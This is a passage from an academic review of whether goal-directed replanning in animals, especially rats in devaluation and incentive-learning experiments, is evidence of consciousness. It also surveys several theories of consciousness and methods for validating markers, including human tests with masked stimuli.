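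The sweeps may also be a form of routine prediction. As a rat runs along a single path, the decoded location moves from slightly behind it to slightly ahead of it within each theta cycle, even when the rat has nothing to decide. The sweeps at a junction could be the same process with two paths to predict. Fast sequences also occur during sleep, so Lai and colleagues conclude that representing a path does not in itself require intention. Their occurrence during sleep is weaker evidence that the rat does not experience them, because people have experiences when they dream.

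The comparison with human imagination fits the slow, sustained activity in the interface tasks better than it fits the sweeps. People usually take seconds to imagine a route, while the activity Kay and colleagues recorded switches between possible futures about eight times a second. Lai and colleagues suggest that if animals do control fast sequences, these might be a brief consideration of alternatives, distinct from a fuller mental simulation.

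Sweeps are good evidence that a rat's brain represents possible paths one at a time shortly before the rat chooses between them. This makes it more likely that the rat deliberates, and if the sweeps guide its choice, the rat also has some of what access consciousness requires. Sweeps are much weaker evidence of phenomenal consciousness, because decoding a location from place cells would give the same result whether or not the rat experienced anything. A more direct test would be to record fast sweeps in people as they choose a route and ask whether they pictured the path their hippocampus had just represented.

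## The argument from felt value

A rat choosing between grain and sugar needs to know what each food is worth to it at that moment. Dickinson and Balleine have argued that it learns this through conscious feeling. On their view, hunger or nausea affects the value of a food only through the pleasure or disgust the animal feels when it eats that food while hungry or nauseous. If they are right, a rat that passes a devaluation test must have had experiences.

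Dickinson illustrates the idea with a story from a holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and vomited. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he got near the stalls and saw the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth. The illness had turned him against watermelon, but this did not affect his plan to get some until he encountered the fruit again.

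### Tasting the food again

In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson investigated how illness makes a rat stop working for a food. One possibility was that the food becomes a signal of coming illness. If so, a single bout of illness after eating should be enough to reduce lever pressing. The other possibility, which they drew from John Garcia's work on taste aversion, was that illness creates only a hidden link between the food and nausea. The rat would then have no reason to stop pressing until it tasted the food again and found it disgusting.

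*Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes how the 1991 experiments separated these possibilities. Thirsty rats pressed a lever for sugar solution in a single session and then received an injection of lithium chloride, either immediately or after a delay. Some drank the sugar again before the extinction test. Only rats that had fallen ill straight after the session and had since tasted the sugar again pressed less. Rats that had fallen ill straight after the session but had not tasted it again kept pressing as though the sugar were as good as before.

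Dickinson and Balleine call this process incentive learning: learning what a result is worth in a given bodily state by consuming it in that state. The usual devaluation procedures give the rat a chance to learn this way. When experimenters pair a food with illness several times, the rat tastes the food again at each later pairing. When they devalue grain with a large meal of it, the rat is still eating grain as it becomes full.

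Hunger gave similar results. *Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment by Balleine in which rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for one of two unfamiliar foods, high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution. Balleine then made some of the rats hungry and tested them without food. According to *Animal emotion*, the hungry rats pressed no more than the others, but rats that had already eaten the food while hungry did adjust their pressing. Thirst works the same way, as in Dickinson and Dawson's experiment with sugar solution and pellets.

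Long training can hide incentive learning. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995) studied rats that learned to press a lever for food pellets while hungry and then ate the pellets when they were not hungry. After extended training, this experience no longer reduced their pressing, which looks like a habit. But they kept pressing because they had eaten the pellets many times while hungry, not because they had practiced more with the lever. When heavily trained rats ate more of the pellets without being hungry, their pressing did fall. A rat may therefore keep working for a food because it has much more evidence that the food is good than that it isn't.

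### Blocking the nausea

If a rat learns the food's new value from its own disgust, preventing the disgust should prevent the learning, even if the rat tastes the food again. Balleine, Garner and Dickinson tested this in 1995 with ondansetron, a drug that relieves nausea. They first confirmed that giving rats the drug before they tasted the food weakened an aversion they had already acquired.

Thirsty rats pressed a lever and pulled a chain, one action for a sugar solution and the other for a salt solution. After this single session, an injection of lithium chloride made them ill. The rats then tasted both drinks again, one after an injection of ondansetron and the other after an injection without the drug. In the extinction test, they favoured the action that had earned the drink they re-tasted under ondansetron.

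Each rat had fallen ill after both drinks and had tasted both again, so neither the illness nor the second taste can explain the preference. The drinks differed in how the rat's body reacted to the second taste. In other experiments, ondansetron reduced rats' rejection movements to a taste paired with lithium but not to bitter quinine, so the drug does not dull every unpleasant taste.

The preference was the same whether or not the rats were on ondansetron during the test. They had apparently stored the drinks' new values when they tasted them, and could use those values at the lever without feeling sick. Balleine and Dickinson (2000), in *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, found further evidence that rats store such values. Damage to the taste region of a rat's insular cortex weakened the effect of a filling meal on its actions, but only in an extinction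 test, when the rat had to remember the food's value.

These results limit what the argument can show about the moment of choice. Even if the rat consciously felt disgust, it did so in an earlier session, perhaps a day or more before it replanned. It could have used the stored value to choose at the lever without any feeling at the time.

### The premises

Dickinson and Balleine's argument can be set out as follows.

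1. A goal-directed action depends on the value the animal currently assigns to the result.
2. Hunger, thirst and nausea do not set this value directly. The animal learns it by consuming the result in that bodily state.
3. The animal learns the value from its own reaction to the result, such as pleasure or disgust.
4. The reaction can teach the animal this value only if the animal feels it. **This is the disputed premise.**
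5. Therefore, an animal whose goal-directed actions show incentive learning has conscious feelings.

The re-tasting experiments are evidence that a bodily state does not set a goal's value directly, and the ondansetron experiment is evidence that the animal learns from its reaction. Neither shows that the reaction has to be felt. Ondansetron presumably changes the bodily process behind nausea as well as any feeling of nausea, so the experiment cannot show which one the rat learns from.

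The case for feeling rests on the problem of how two parts of the mind work together. *An Interface Problem* explains it with a rat that presses a lever and then enters a food compartment to get sugar solution. Preferences guide some of the rat's actions and bodily states such as thirst guide others, so the two need to agree often enough for the rat to get its drink. Dickinson and Balleine propose that experience connects them. The rat's body reacts to the sugar, and because the rat is aware of this reaction, it can adjust its preferences.

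Dickinson and Balleine argue that the indirect arrangement, though seemingly less simple than having thirst set the preferences directly, frees goal-directed actions from "the tyranny of primary motivation". An animal that learns values from its reactions can come to prefer a food its ancestors never encountered, or stop seeking one that has made it ill.

Moncoucy, Dołęga and colleagues (2025), in *The value of consciousness*, offer a related account of why such reactions should be felt. No organism can directly perceive how an action affects its chances of survival and reproduction. They argue that pleasant and unpleasant feelings evolved as approximate signals of these effects, and that other brain systems use the signals to control behaviour flexibly. Their main example is pain asymbolia, a condition in which people can tell where they are injured but do not mind. They show no distress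 and do not try to protect themselves, even when the injury could do lasting damage.

Pain asymbolia is good evidence that unpleasantness matters for behaviour. But the condition usually results from brain damage or drugs that change how the brain processes pain as well as how pain feels, so it cannot show what would happen if the same processing took place without the feeling. Moncoucy and colleagues accept that an unconscious system could in principle perform the same function, though they regard this as only a logical possibility.

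Feeling might also help an animal compare things as different as food, water and warmth. *Towards a comparative science of emotion* reports a proposal that conscious pleasure provides a common currency for such choices. An animal needs some common scale to decide whether a tastier meal is worth getting cold for, but that scale could be unconscious.

### Incentive learning without feeling

A simple agent can reproduce the pattern. Suppose it keeps a table with a value for each food in each bodily state. While hungry, it has learned that sugar solution and pellets are each worth 8. When it first becomes thirsty, the entries for thirst are blank, so it uses the values for hunger and has no preference. It then consumes both foods while thirsty. An internal sensor measures how much each one improves its water balance, and the agent enters 9 for the sugar solution and 1 for the pellets. From then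 on, it chooses the sugar solution when thirsty.

No step in this agent's procedure requires feeling, yet the agent has to consume a food in a given state to learn the food's value in that state. If a drug disturbed the sensor, the agent would store the wrong value and use it later, just as the rats did after ondansetron.

*For a science of layered mechanisms* similarly objects to the idea that pleasure is necessary for pursuing goals, because engineering models of purposive systems do without it. It adds that people reach many goals, such as carrying out a dull duty, without getting any pleasure from them. But it allows that pleasure helps people learn how to evaluate goals, which is close to the role that Dickinson and Balleine give it.

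The table shows that incentive learning does not logically require consciousness. It is weaker evidence about rats, because they might use feeling to do what the agent does with a sensor. *Assessing tests of animal consciousness* (Dung, 2022) points out that a clever enough engineer can build a machine to pass almost any test of consciousness. Dung doesn't count this heavily against tests for animals, because animals, unlike machines, share an evolutionary history with people. The more pressing question is whether creatures like us can learn values from unconscious reactions.

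### The salt experiment

In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge challenged a different premise with an experiment in which value seemed to change before the animal tasted anything. A small metal stick came out of the cage wall with a sound. Eight seconds later it withdrew, and a device squirted extremely salty water into the rat's mouth. The rats, which had never been short of salt, learned to avoid the stick, and one stayed pressed against the opposite wall.

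The experimenters then injected the rats with drugs that produce a strong craving for salt. When the stick next appeared, without any salty water, the rats went straight to it and gnawed it. They had never tasted salt while craving it, so they could not have learned from experience that they would now enjoy it. Their new bodily state had changed their behaviour directly.

A defender can reply that the argument concerns only goal-directed actions, and that approaching the stick is not a goal-directed action. The salty water had come whatever the rat did, so the rat had no reason to believe that gnawing the stick would bring more. It may have been attracted to the stick merely as a signal of salt.

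This reply does not depend only on the salt experiment, because Balleine had found the same contrast within single animals. In his hunger experiments, a rat first pressed a lever and then pushed open a panel to reach the food. Some rats had trained while hungry and had never eaten the food when full. When he tested them full, they pressed the lever often but rarely pushed the panel. Others had trained when they were not hungry. When he tested them hungry, they pressed the lever slowly but often pushed the panel. The change in hunger had affected how often the rats pushed the panel, next to the food, without affecting their lever pressing.

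Balleine and colleagues examined this difference in 2005 by making rats perform two actions in a fixed order, either pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, or the reverse. The first action earned nothing unless the rat also performed the second. After up to 15 sessions of working for water, the thirsty rats had one session in which the sequence earned sugar solution, and then received lithium chloride. Each of the two experiments used 16 rats.

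| Treatment after the sugar session | First action in the test | Last action in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Illness six hours later | not reduced | not reduced |
| Illness immediately | not reduced | reduced |
| Illness immediately, then sugar tasted again | reduced | reduced |

Illness alone thus reduced the action closest to the sugar, but the rats reduced the earlier action only after tasting the sugar again. When Balleine and colleagues later let the rats earn sugar again, those that had re-tasted it and those that had only tasted water gave up both actions at similar rates, so a stronger aversion in the rats that re-tasted the sugar cannot explain the earlier difference.

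The results may also explain a finding by Robert Rescorla that suggests incentive learning is not always necessary. In the early 1990s he trained rats to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, then paired one of the foods with illness once. The rats performed the action that had earned that food less often, even though they had not tasted it again. But Rescorla's rats did not have to push a panel to reach their food, so the lever and chain were the last step before it. In 1995 Balleine and others found that removing the panel from their apparatus made lever pressing directly sensitive to hunger.

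Balleine and colleagues suggest that seeing a lever or chain next to the food excites the rat because it associates the object with food, and that illness removes this excitement immediately. On this account, the earlier action depends on the value the rat has learned by tasting the food. Lesion studies in rats give some support for two separate processes. Damage to the shell of the nucleus accumbens stops food signals from boosting an action but leaves the action sensitive to devaluation, while damage to the core impairs that sensitivity but not the boost.

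They also consider an explanation that needs only one process. The last action might become linked to the sugar's most noticeable features, and the first action to its less noticeable ones. Illness would mainly create an aversion to the noticeable features. When the rat tasted the sugar again, it would encounter both kinds of feature together, and the aversion would spread to the less noticeable ones. On this explanation, re-tasting matters because it extends an association, and the rat does not have to consult a feeling to learn the sugar's value.

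The reply to Robinson and Berridge therefore preserves the claim about goal-directed actions, but it means accepting that a rat's brain can combine a bodily state with a remembered taste and change the rat's behaviour without any new experience of pleasure. Dickinson and Balleine then have to explain why a goal's value depends on feeling when a signal's attraction does not.

### Liking without awareness

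Piotr Winkielman and Kent Berridge have argued that people can have pleasant and unpleasant reactions that they do not feel. In the best-known experiment, published in 2005, Winkielman, Berridge and Julia Wilbarger showed people happy or angry faces too briefly for them to notice. Thirsty people then poured and drank more of a fruit drink after happy faces than after angry ones, but their ratings of their own mood did not change. In a second experiment, the hidden faces affected how much thirsty people said they would pay for the drink.

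If a reaction that people don't feel can change the value they place on a drink, then the disputed premise is doubtful. *Pleasure and Desire* similarly holds that pleasure has a feel when it is conscious but can also occur unconsciously. However, the experiment did not directly test incentive learning. The faces were unrelated to the drink's effect on thirst, the drink was already in front of people, and nobody measured whether they would later work harder to get it. People may also have had slight feelings that a mood rating did not detect.

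Berridge and Robinson had raised a further difficulty in a 1998 review, which separated "liking", the pleasure reaction to a reward, from "wanting", the pull it exerts. They destroyed up to 99 per cent of the dopamine in two regions of rats' brains. The rats no longer sought food or ate unaided, but their liking was normal. They still reacted to sugar with the usual tongue and mouth movements, and they learned to react with disgust to a taste that was followed by illness. In other experiments, stimulating certain brain areas made animals work harder for food but did not increase their signs of pleasure.

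Pleasure therefore cannot be the only reason an animal seeks a food. Dickinson and Balleine can accept this, because much of the "wanting" that Berridge studies is attraction to signals. But *“Liking” as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value* identifies a problem within incentive learning itself. When animals discover that a new taste comes with good or bad nutrition, their liking for the taste changes much less than their wanting. An animal that relied on liking to judge a food's worth would therefore learn only part of what the food was worth.

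*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* presents the view that hunger and thirst act mainly by raising the value of their own rewards, increasing both wanting and liking. This is consistent with Dickinson and Balleine's account of what happens when a hungry rat tastes food. The two accounts differ on what happens before the hungry rat has tasted it, and the lever experiments support Dickinson and Balleine on this point, at least for actions some way from the food.

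### Butlin's case and Dung's standards

The philosopher Patrick Butlin connected these questions to the wider search for markers of consciousness in a 2020 paper, *Affective experience and evidence for animal consciousness*. Dung cites it for the proposal that goal-directed action selection is an indicator of consciousness, and also to support looking for widespread and complex integration of information. Incentive learning fits both descriptions, since a rat has to combine the taste of a food, the state of its body and its knowledge of what a lever does.

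If consciousness causes a behaviour in people, we may infer that it causes the same behaviour in an animal, unless we have evidence against it. But Dung argues that this inference works only if the behaviour always depends on consciousness in people. Sleepwalkers can drive, for example, so flexible driving would be poor evidence of consciousness in another creature. The same problem arises for incentive learning if people can also learn what a food is worth from a reaction they do not feel.

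Dung discusses the philosopher Jonathan Birch's suggestion that consciousness may make a task faster or more reliable without being necessary for it. If so, an animal that performed the task with a speed or reliability that people achieve only when conscious would provide some evidence of consciousness. For incentive learning, researchers could give people a new food while they were hungry or full, and vary whether they noticed their own reaction to it. If only those who noticed later changed how hard they worked for the food, the disputed premise would have direct support, and the experiments with rats would be much stronger evidence that rats feel.

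## Theories that tie planning to consciousness

Dickinson and Balleine link consciousness to learning what a food is worth, while other researchers link it to planning itself. These researchers think conscious experience provides something an animal needs to choose between possible actions, but they disagree about what that is.

### A survey of the present situation

The neuroscientist Cyriel Pennartz proposed in *Consciousness, Representation, Action* (2018) that consciousness supports deliberate, goal-directed behaviour in particular. Pennartz and colleagues developed the idea a year later, describing consciousness as a multisensory survey of one's present situation, including one's own body. For example, someone waiting to cross a road sees and hears a bus, feels the kerb underfoot, and experiences all this as a single scene that includes them. The scene stays steady when they blink but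 changes when the bus moves.

Reflexes and habits need little more than a stimulus. The heat of a candle flame, for example, is enough to make a hand pull away. A complex decision depends on many things at once, such as what each option is worth, how much effort it takes and where everything is. Even a worthless object matters if it blocks the way. Pennartz and colleagues argue that an animal could hardly make such decisions without a quick grasp of the whole situation. They add that the brain systems most closely linked to consciousness use a great deal of energy, which suggests that consciousness helps animals to survive.

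The energy argument shows that these brain systems are useful, but they might be just as useful without any experience. Pennartz and colleagues reply that without the survey an animal would have to grope around in the dark. This answers the objection only if having the survey is the same as having experiences. *How to Live in the Moment* argues more generally that claims about what consciousness does need experimental evidence, because evolutionary reasoning alone cannot adequately test them.

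The survey is also only loosely connected to the lever experiments. Pennartz and colleagues acknowledge that a goal-directed action need not involve a complex decision, and the sated rat has only two levers to consider. They connect the two by arguing that goal-directed behaviour excludes habits and reflexes, which run largely without awareness, and that it relies on many of the same brain structures as model-based learning. But a rat can pass a devaluation test by using stored predictions, and would then have little need for a survey when choosing.

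Pennartz and colleagues therefore make goal-directed behaviour one of six indicators of consciousness.

| Indicator | What would count in favour of consciousness |
|---|---|
| Goal-directed behaviour and model-based learning | Actions change when the outcome's value or the contingency changes |
| Brain anatomy and physiology | The brain has a cortex and thalamus, or structures that do similar work |
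| Perception and judgements about it | The animal detects stimuli much as people do and can indicate whether it perceived them |
| Episodic memory | The animal remembers what happened, where and when |
| Illusions and ambiguous figures | The animal responds to a contour or movement that is not there |
| Visuospatial behaviour | The animal treats objects as staying in place while it moves around |

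Pennartz and colleagues look for agreement among the six indicators, much as doctors add up scores from several simple tests to rate an unresponsive patient on the Glasgow Coma Scale. The researchers have not yet worked out a points system and expect each indicator's weight to differ between species.

They have two reservations about the first indicator. One is that neither goal-directed behaviour nor model-based learning by definition requires a survey. Some of the brain's models concern things we cannot perceive, such as how a dish of food came to be on the table, and can guide a decision without our being aware of them.

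The other worry is that a system might produce the same behaviour in a different way. A machine with processors much faster than neurons could examine the objects around it one at a time and add up the evidence, without forming an overall survey. Pennartz and colleagues leave open whether such a machine would have some other kind of consciousness. This worry is less serious for animals, because their neurons are too slow for that strategy to be attractive.

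A monkey called Helen may show what losing the visual survey is like. Surgeons had removed nearly all of her primary visual cortex. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey found that she could still cross a room full of obstacles, pick up food from the floor and catch passing flies. But she could not reach for an object unless she had just looked straight at it. She repeatedly tried to pick up a piece of black tape stuck to the floor, each time as if she had never seen it before.

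Helen could pursue goals by sight even though, on this interpretation, she had no stable visual scene. Her other senses were intact, so she was probably conscious in other ways. Humphrey's observations don't show whether she could replan, because he did not run a devaluation test. But her trouble with the tape suggests that a stable survey helps an animal apply what it has learned about a particular object.

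### What else consciousness might contribute

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, is the best-known rival. Birch (2020), in *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, describes the workspace as a mechanism that gathers information from perception, emotion and memory and broadcasts the result to many other systems, including those for planning, decision-making and speech. On this theory, information is conscious while the brain is broadcasting it.

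A broadcast would explain how the sated rat combines its knowledge of the left lever with its new distaste for grain, but a more limited connection between the two could explain it too. The circuit that Balleine and his colleagues identified links a few brain regions, and the lesion experiments don't show that the information spreads beyond them.

Baldassarre and Granato (2023), in *A Neurocomputational Account of Consciousness*, propose that consciousness helps an agent alter its internal representations to suit its goal. The agent can remove or add detail, take a representation apart, or combine several. Someone who needs to open a tin of paint without a screwdriver might ignore a coin's value, think only of its thin edge, and picture the edge under the lid. This gives the person new knowledge. Baldassarre and Granato suggest that experience arises because the agent controls and perceives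 this inner simulation much as it does the outside world.

The sated rat is a borderline case for this theory because it already has both facts it needs, and combining them may only require looking up a value. A better test would be whether an animal can solve a problem with new means or pursue a goal it has never had before.

Droege, Schwob and Weiss (2021) hold in *Fishnition* that consciousness represents the present moment, and that it evolved because flexible action depends on knowing how things are now. They define flexibility as adapting both goals and actions to the situation. In simple conditioning, past training fixes a single response. A flexible animal treats its past as one consideration among several, so it has to distinguish what is happening now from what happened before. It also needs up-to-date information to tell whether its action is working.

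On this account, consciousness keeps track of the current situation so that an action can continue or change course. It need not make the decision, and Droege and colleagues accept evidence that people often decide, and begin to act, before they feel that they have decided. The account fits an animal finding its way around a new obstacle better than it fits the rat at the levers, which may have stored the grain's new value during its meal and has nothing to monitor when it makes its first press.

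### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka began by asking when consciousness evolved. They took their method from the chemist Tibor Gánti, who had looked for a single trait that would show the transition to life was complete. He chose unlimited heredity, the ability to produce an open-ended range of inherited variations, because he thought only a system with all the basic capacities of life could have it. Ginsburg and Jablonka looked for a similar marker of consciousness among kinds of learning. Not every kind qualifies. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* notes that people can learn a surprising amount from stimuli they do not consciously perceive.

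Their proposed marker is unlimited associative learning. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, list five abilities that distinguish it from simpler learning:

- The animal can learn about a combination of features as a whole.
- It can learn about stimuli that are new to it and have no built-in significance.
- It can build chains, so that a stimulus it has learned about gives significance to another.
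- It can connect a stimulus with a result that comes after the stimulus has ended.
- It can quickly change the value it gives to a stimulus or an action, as it must in a devaluation test.

Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, explain how to test the first ability. Suppose a light alone or a tone alone leads to something bad, but the two together lead to food. An animal that adds up what it has learned about each part will avoid the combination. To approach the combination, an animal has to treat it as something distinct from its parts.

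Birch and colleagues argue that an animal with all five abilities also needs selective attention, a way to broadcast information, a way to distinguish itself from the world, and several other capacities. They believe most researchers would agree that the full list is enough for consciousness in a living organism. Higher-order theorists would disagree, because they think a creature must also represent its own mental states. Birch and colleagues accept that their approach is incompatible with that view.

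Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, say that these learning abilities imply goal-directed behaviour in Dickinson and Balleine's sense. Goal-directed behaviour does not imply all five abilities, because a rat that passes a devaluation test has shown only one of them. Birch and colleagues predict that the abilities develop together, evolve together and are impaired together after brain damage. If so, finding one ability in an animal makes the others more likely. But experimenters have mostly studied the abilities separately, so the prediction still needs testing.

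Droege and colleagues object that Ginsburg and Jablonka never explain why attention, broadcasting and the rest must be conscious. They try to avoid this problem by describing consciousness by its function, as a representation of the present, but the same question arises for their theory. A simple model-based agent has to keep track of where it is now to plan, and few people would call it conscious for that reason. Droege and colleagues could require a richer representation that combines many sources, but they would then have to explain why that representation is felt.

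### Is volition conscious by nature?

The philosopher Tim Bayne argues that volition is essentially conscious. In *Agency as a Marker of Consciousness* (2013), he considers an infant reaching for a toy and a lioness tracking a gazelle. It is natural to assume that each is conscious of what guides its behaviour, and Bayne takes intentional action to be a sign of consciousness in general.

People control many details of their movements unconsciously, such as how wide the hand opens to grasp a cup. This is compatible with Bayne's view if the person consciously chose to pick up the cup. Sleepwalkers are a harder case because they can look purposeful. A defender of the view has to say either that they are slightly conscious or that they do not exercise volition.

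The second answer would weaken the case for replanning as a marker of consciousness. If an act must be conscious to be volitional, changes in lever pressing cannot establish that a rat acted volitionally until other evidence has shown that the rat is conscious. Bayne's argument therefore supports that case only if the actions that pass the replanning tests are volitional in his sense as well as the learning theorists'.

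### The thirsty blindsight patient

People with blindsight have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but they do better than chance when asked to guess what is there. In *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness* (1995), Block discussed a thirsty blindsight patient with a glass of water in his blind field. The patient does not reach for the glass, even though he might well guess correctly if asked whether it was there.

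Some researchers had concluded that the function of phenomenal consciousness must be to make information available to guide action. They reasoned that the patient has information about the glass and lacks only the experience of seeing it. Block replied that the patient also lacks access consciousness. He cannot use the information to reason about his thirst or plan a movement, which is enough to explain why he does not reach. The case therefore shows what access consciousness does, but it doesn't settle whether phenomenal consciousness has any function.

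Block separated access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness by imagining a person with "superblindsight", who has learned to guess what is in his blind field without prompting. The thought that there is a glass of water on his left comes to him as the answer to a sum might. He reaches for the glass when he is thirsty, yet he has no visual experience of it. If such a person is possible, someone could replan on the basis of access alone.

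Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by what it does, reply in part that nobody has found a case of superblindsight. In ordinary blindsight, experience and access disappear together. We would expect this if they were the same thing, but also if the damaged part of the brain were necessary for both, so blindsight alone cannot show whether they are the same.

Daniel Dennett objected that Block had overlooked how little information blindsight provides. A patient may be able to tell a cross from a circle, while someone with normal sight who looks at a glass of water takes in its shape, the water level and the light on the rim. If the superblindsight patient had all this detail at once and could use it as freely as anyone else, it would be much less clear what he was missing. Block can reply that even information this detailed need not feel like anything, and the two sides are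 then relying on different intuitions about what is possible.

A more modest reply is that a marker need not be caused by what it marks. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, although the storm does not cause it to fall. Likewise, even if access alone causes replanning, replanning could be evidence of experience, provided that creatures with the right sort of access usually have experiences too.

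Block's argument still matters for animals, because if experience helps a creature to replan, we have a reason to expect the two to go together in other species. Otherwise, they might go together in people only because of how human brains are built. The blindsight patient can't tell us which is true, partly because his case shows what happens to unseen information in a conscious brain. A creature with no experience at all might organise its behaviour quite differently.

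### Doubts about complex behaviour

Nieder's *In search for consciousness in animals* (2022) criticises Pennartz, Droege and others for relying on abilities that can operate without consciousness. He observes that people drive to work, change gear and obey traffic signs with little awareness of doing so. Some complicated movements do not even need a brain. A sea turtle's spinal cord, for example, can control scratching by itself. Nieder therefore thinks we should assume a complex behaviour is unconscious until we have good reason to think otherwise.

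Nieder's examples support caution about complex behaviour in general, but they aren't examples of replanning. Driving a familiar route is a practised skill, and the driver may go straight past a shop where they meant to stop. Drivers who find the road closed usually start paying attention. To apply his objection to replanning, Nieder would need a case in which people adjust to a new value or contingency without being aware of the relevant information.

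He proposes working memory and voluntary attention as better indicators. In one standard test of working memory, the animal sees a sample, waits while the screen is blank, and then picks the matching picture. The sample changes from trial to trial, so the animal has to keep the current one in mind rather than rely on a fixed response. An ordinary devaluation test would not require this, because the rat can retrieve what the lever brings and what grain is worth from long-term memory.

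But Nieder's indicators face a similar difficulty. He acknowledges that some researchers dispute whether working memory is always conscious, and that people can attend to a place without being aware of a stimulus there. Researchers who choose a different ability must therefore still check whether it depends on consciousness.

### How to validate a marker

Dung recommends checking markers first in people, who can report what they experienced. His example is trace conditioning, in which a tone ends shortly before a puff of air reaches the eye, and the person gradually starts to blink at the tone. In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire reported that people learned this only if they became aware that the tone predicted the puff. Dung considers trace conditioning a better marker than behaviours without such support.

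Droege and colleagues suggest that attention could explain the results of the same experiment, without awareness being necessary for learning. Clark and Squire's participants were watching a silent film, and those who concentrated on it may have failed both to notice the connection between the stimuli and to learn it. Droege and colleagues also cite reports of trace conditioning with stimuli that people did not consciously perceive, and in patients in a vegetative state. To rule out attention as an explanation, an experiment on replanning would have to keep people's attention constant while changing what they are aware of.

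Another way to check a test for consciousness is to see whether subjects that are almost certainly not conscious can pass it. Dung describes a proposal by Georgia Mason and Michelle Lavery to use plants and single-celled organisms, spinal cords disconnected from the brain, mammals and birds without the upper parts of their brains, and people who are anaesthetised or unaware of a stimulus. Some of these can learn by instrumental conditioning, in which the results of a response change how often it occurs, so learning to press a lever for food is a poor marker of consciousness. Passing the devaluation test would be a poor marker too if such subjects also responded less once the result had lost its value.

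The evidence is stronger if conscious and unconscious information have opposite effects. Dung describes an experiment in which people and rhesus monkeys had to find a target on a screen after a cue that always appeared on the wrong side. When the cue lasted a quarter of a second, both species learned to use it and found the target faster. When it lasted about a thirtieth of a second or less, it slowed them down. People reported seeing only the longer cue, and the matching pattern in monkeys suggests that they also saw only the longer one. An equivalent replanning test would need conscious information to produce the new choice and unconscious information to favour the old one.

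Birch builds such checks into a general method he calls theory-light, which he contrasts with starting from a complete theory of human consciousness. The evidence for global workspace theory, for example, comes from healthy adults who can talk, and the theory leaves open how much of their broadcasting system an animal could lack and still be conscious. Weaker requirements for consciousness would cover more animals but have weaker support from human evidence.

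Starting without a theory also has a problem, because a list of similarities between people and animals does not show which similarities matter. Birch points out that learned avoidance often involves conscious experience in people, but it also occurs in a worm with 302 neurons and in rat spinal cords cut off from the brain.

The theory-light method assumes only that consciously perceiving a stimulus makes a group of abilities easier to use with that stimulus. Researchers would first identify these abilities in people by comparing stimuli they notice with stimuli they do not. They would then look for the same group in animals and test whether making a stimulus hard to perceive disrupts all the abilities together. Birch and colleagues predict that people cannot adjust rapidly to a change in value if they are not conscious of the relevant stimulus, and that blindsight patients cannot do so in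 the blind field. If people could adjust without being conscious of the stimulus, rapid devaluation would lose much of its support as a marker of consciousness.

### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 80 per cent of conscious subjects and 40 per cent of non-conscious subjects would pass a replanning test. Before testing a species, a researcher puts the probability that it is conscious at 0.30. By Bayes' rule, the probability after a pass is

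(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.40) = 0.24 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 0.46

After a failure, it is

(0.30 × 0.20) ÷ (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.06 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 0.13

Researchers can roughly estimate the 80 per cent figure by testing people, but nobody knows what the 40 per cent figure should be. Testing plants and spinal cords would not help, because they cannot learn which of two levers brings grain, and their failure would be weak evidence about how a non-conscious animal with a complex brain would perform.

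The result depends heavily on this unknown figure:

| Non-conscious subjects that would pass | Probability of consciousness after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| 40 per cent | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| 80 per cent | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the last row, non-conscious subjects pass as often as conscious ones, so passing is no evidence of consciousness. Pennartz and Nieder disagree largely about which row is closest to the truth. Few non-conscious creatures should pass if replanning requires a survey of the situation, but many should if unconscious processes can replan easily.

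With the original figures, a pass doubles the odds of consciousness and a failure divides them by three, so a failure is stronger evidence. Dung holds that passes generally count for more, since a conscious animal may fail because it lacks intelligence or behaves unlike a human. His view fits different figures, such as 20 per cent of conscious subjects and 5 per cent of non-conscious ones passing. A pass then raises the probability of consciousness from 0.30 to 0.63, and a failure lowers it only to 0.27.

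Nieder also doubts that several abilities can add up to consciousness if none of them requires it. But Pennartz and colleagues use their indicators as evidence, and several pieces of weak evidence can make a strong case. If the probability that an animal is conscious were 0.30, passing two independent tests that each doubled the odds would raise it to 0.63, and passing a third would raise it to 0.77. But the tests may not be independent. A large, well-connected brain might help an animal to replan, remember events and keep track of objects whether or not it was conscious. In that case, passing all three tests would be little more informative than passing one.

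## Human tests of the link with awareness

The nearest substitute for a creature known to be non-conscious is a person who is unaware of a particular piece of information, since people can report what they noticed. If people can replan using information they are unaware of, a creature with no experiences might also pass the test, and taking that as a sign of consciousness would be a false positive. A false negative occurs when a conscious subject fails and the experimenter concludes that it has no experiences.

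### Learning from symbols people cannot see

Most of these experiments use masked stimuli, which appear so briefly, or so closely followed by another image, that viewers do not report seeing them. *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain* (Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people could learn from masked symbols when to take a risk. Twenty people each lay in a brain scanner while abstract symbols appeared for 33 or 50 milliseconds between two scrambled patterns. After each symbol, they could take a risk or play safe. Taking the risk won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another and made no difference after a third. The experimenters encouraged people to follow their intuition.

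By the end, people chose correctly on 63 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent expected from guessing, and won £7.50 on average. They later rated the winning symbols as more likeable than the losing ones, although nobody recognised any of them. Activity in the ventral striatum followed the values that a model-free agent would have learned from the same wins and losses.

The payoffs never changed, so this was not a test of replanning. But if the result is right, a cue that people do not see can acquire a value and guide a choice. Unconscious replanning would require at least that.

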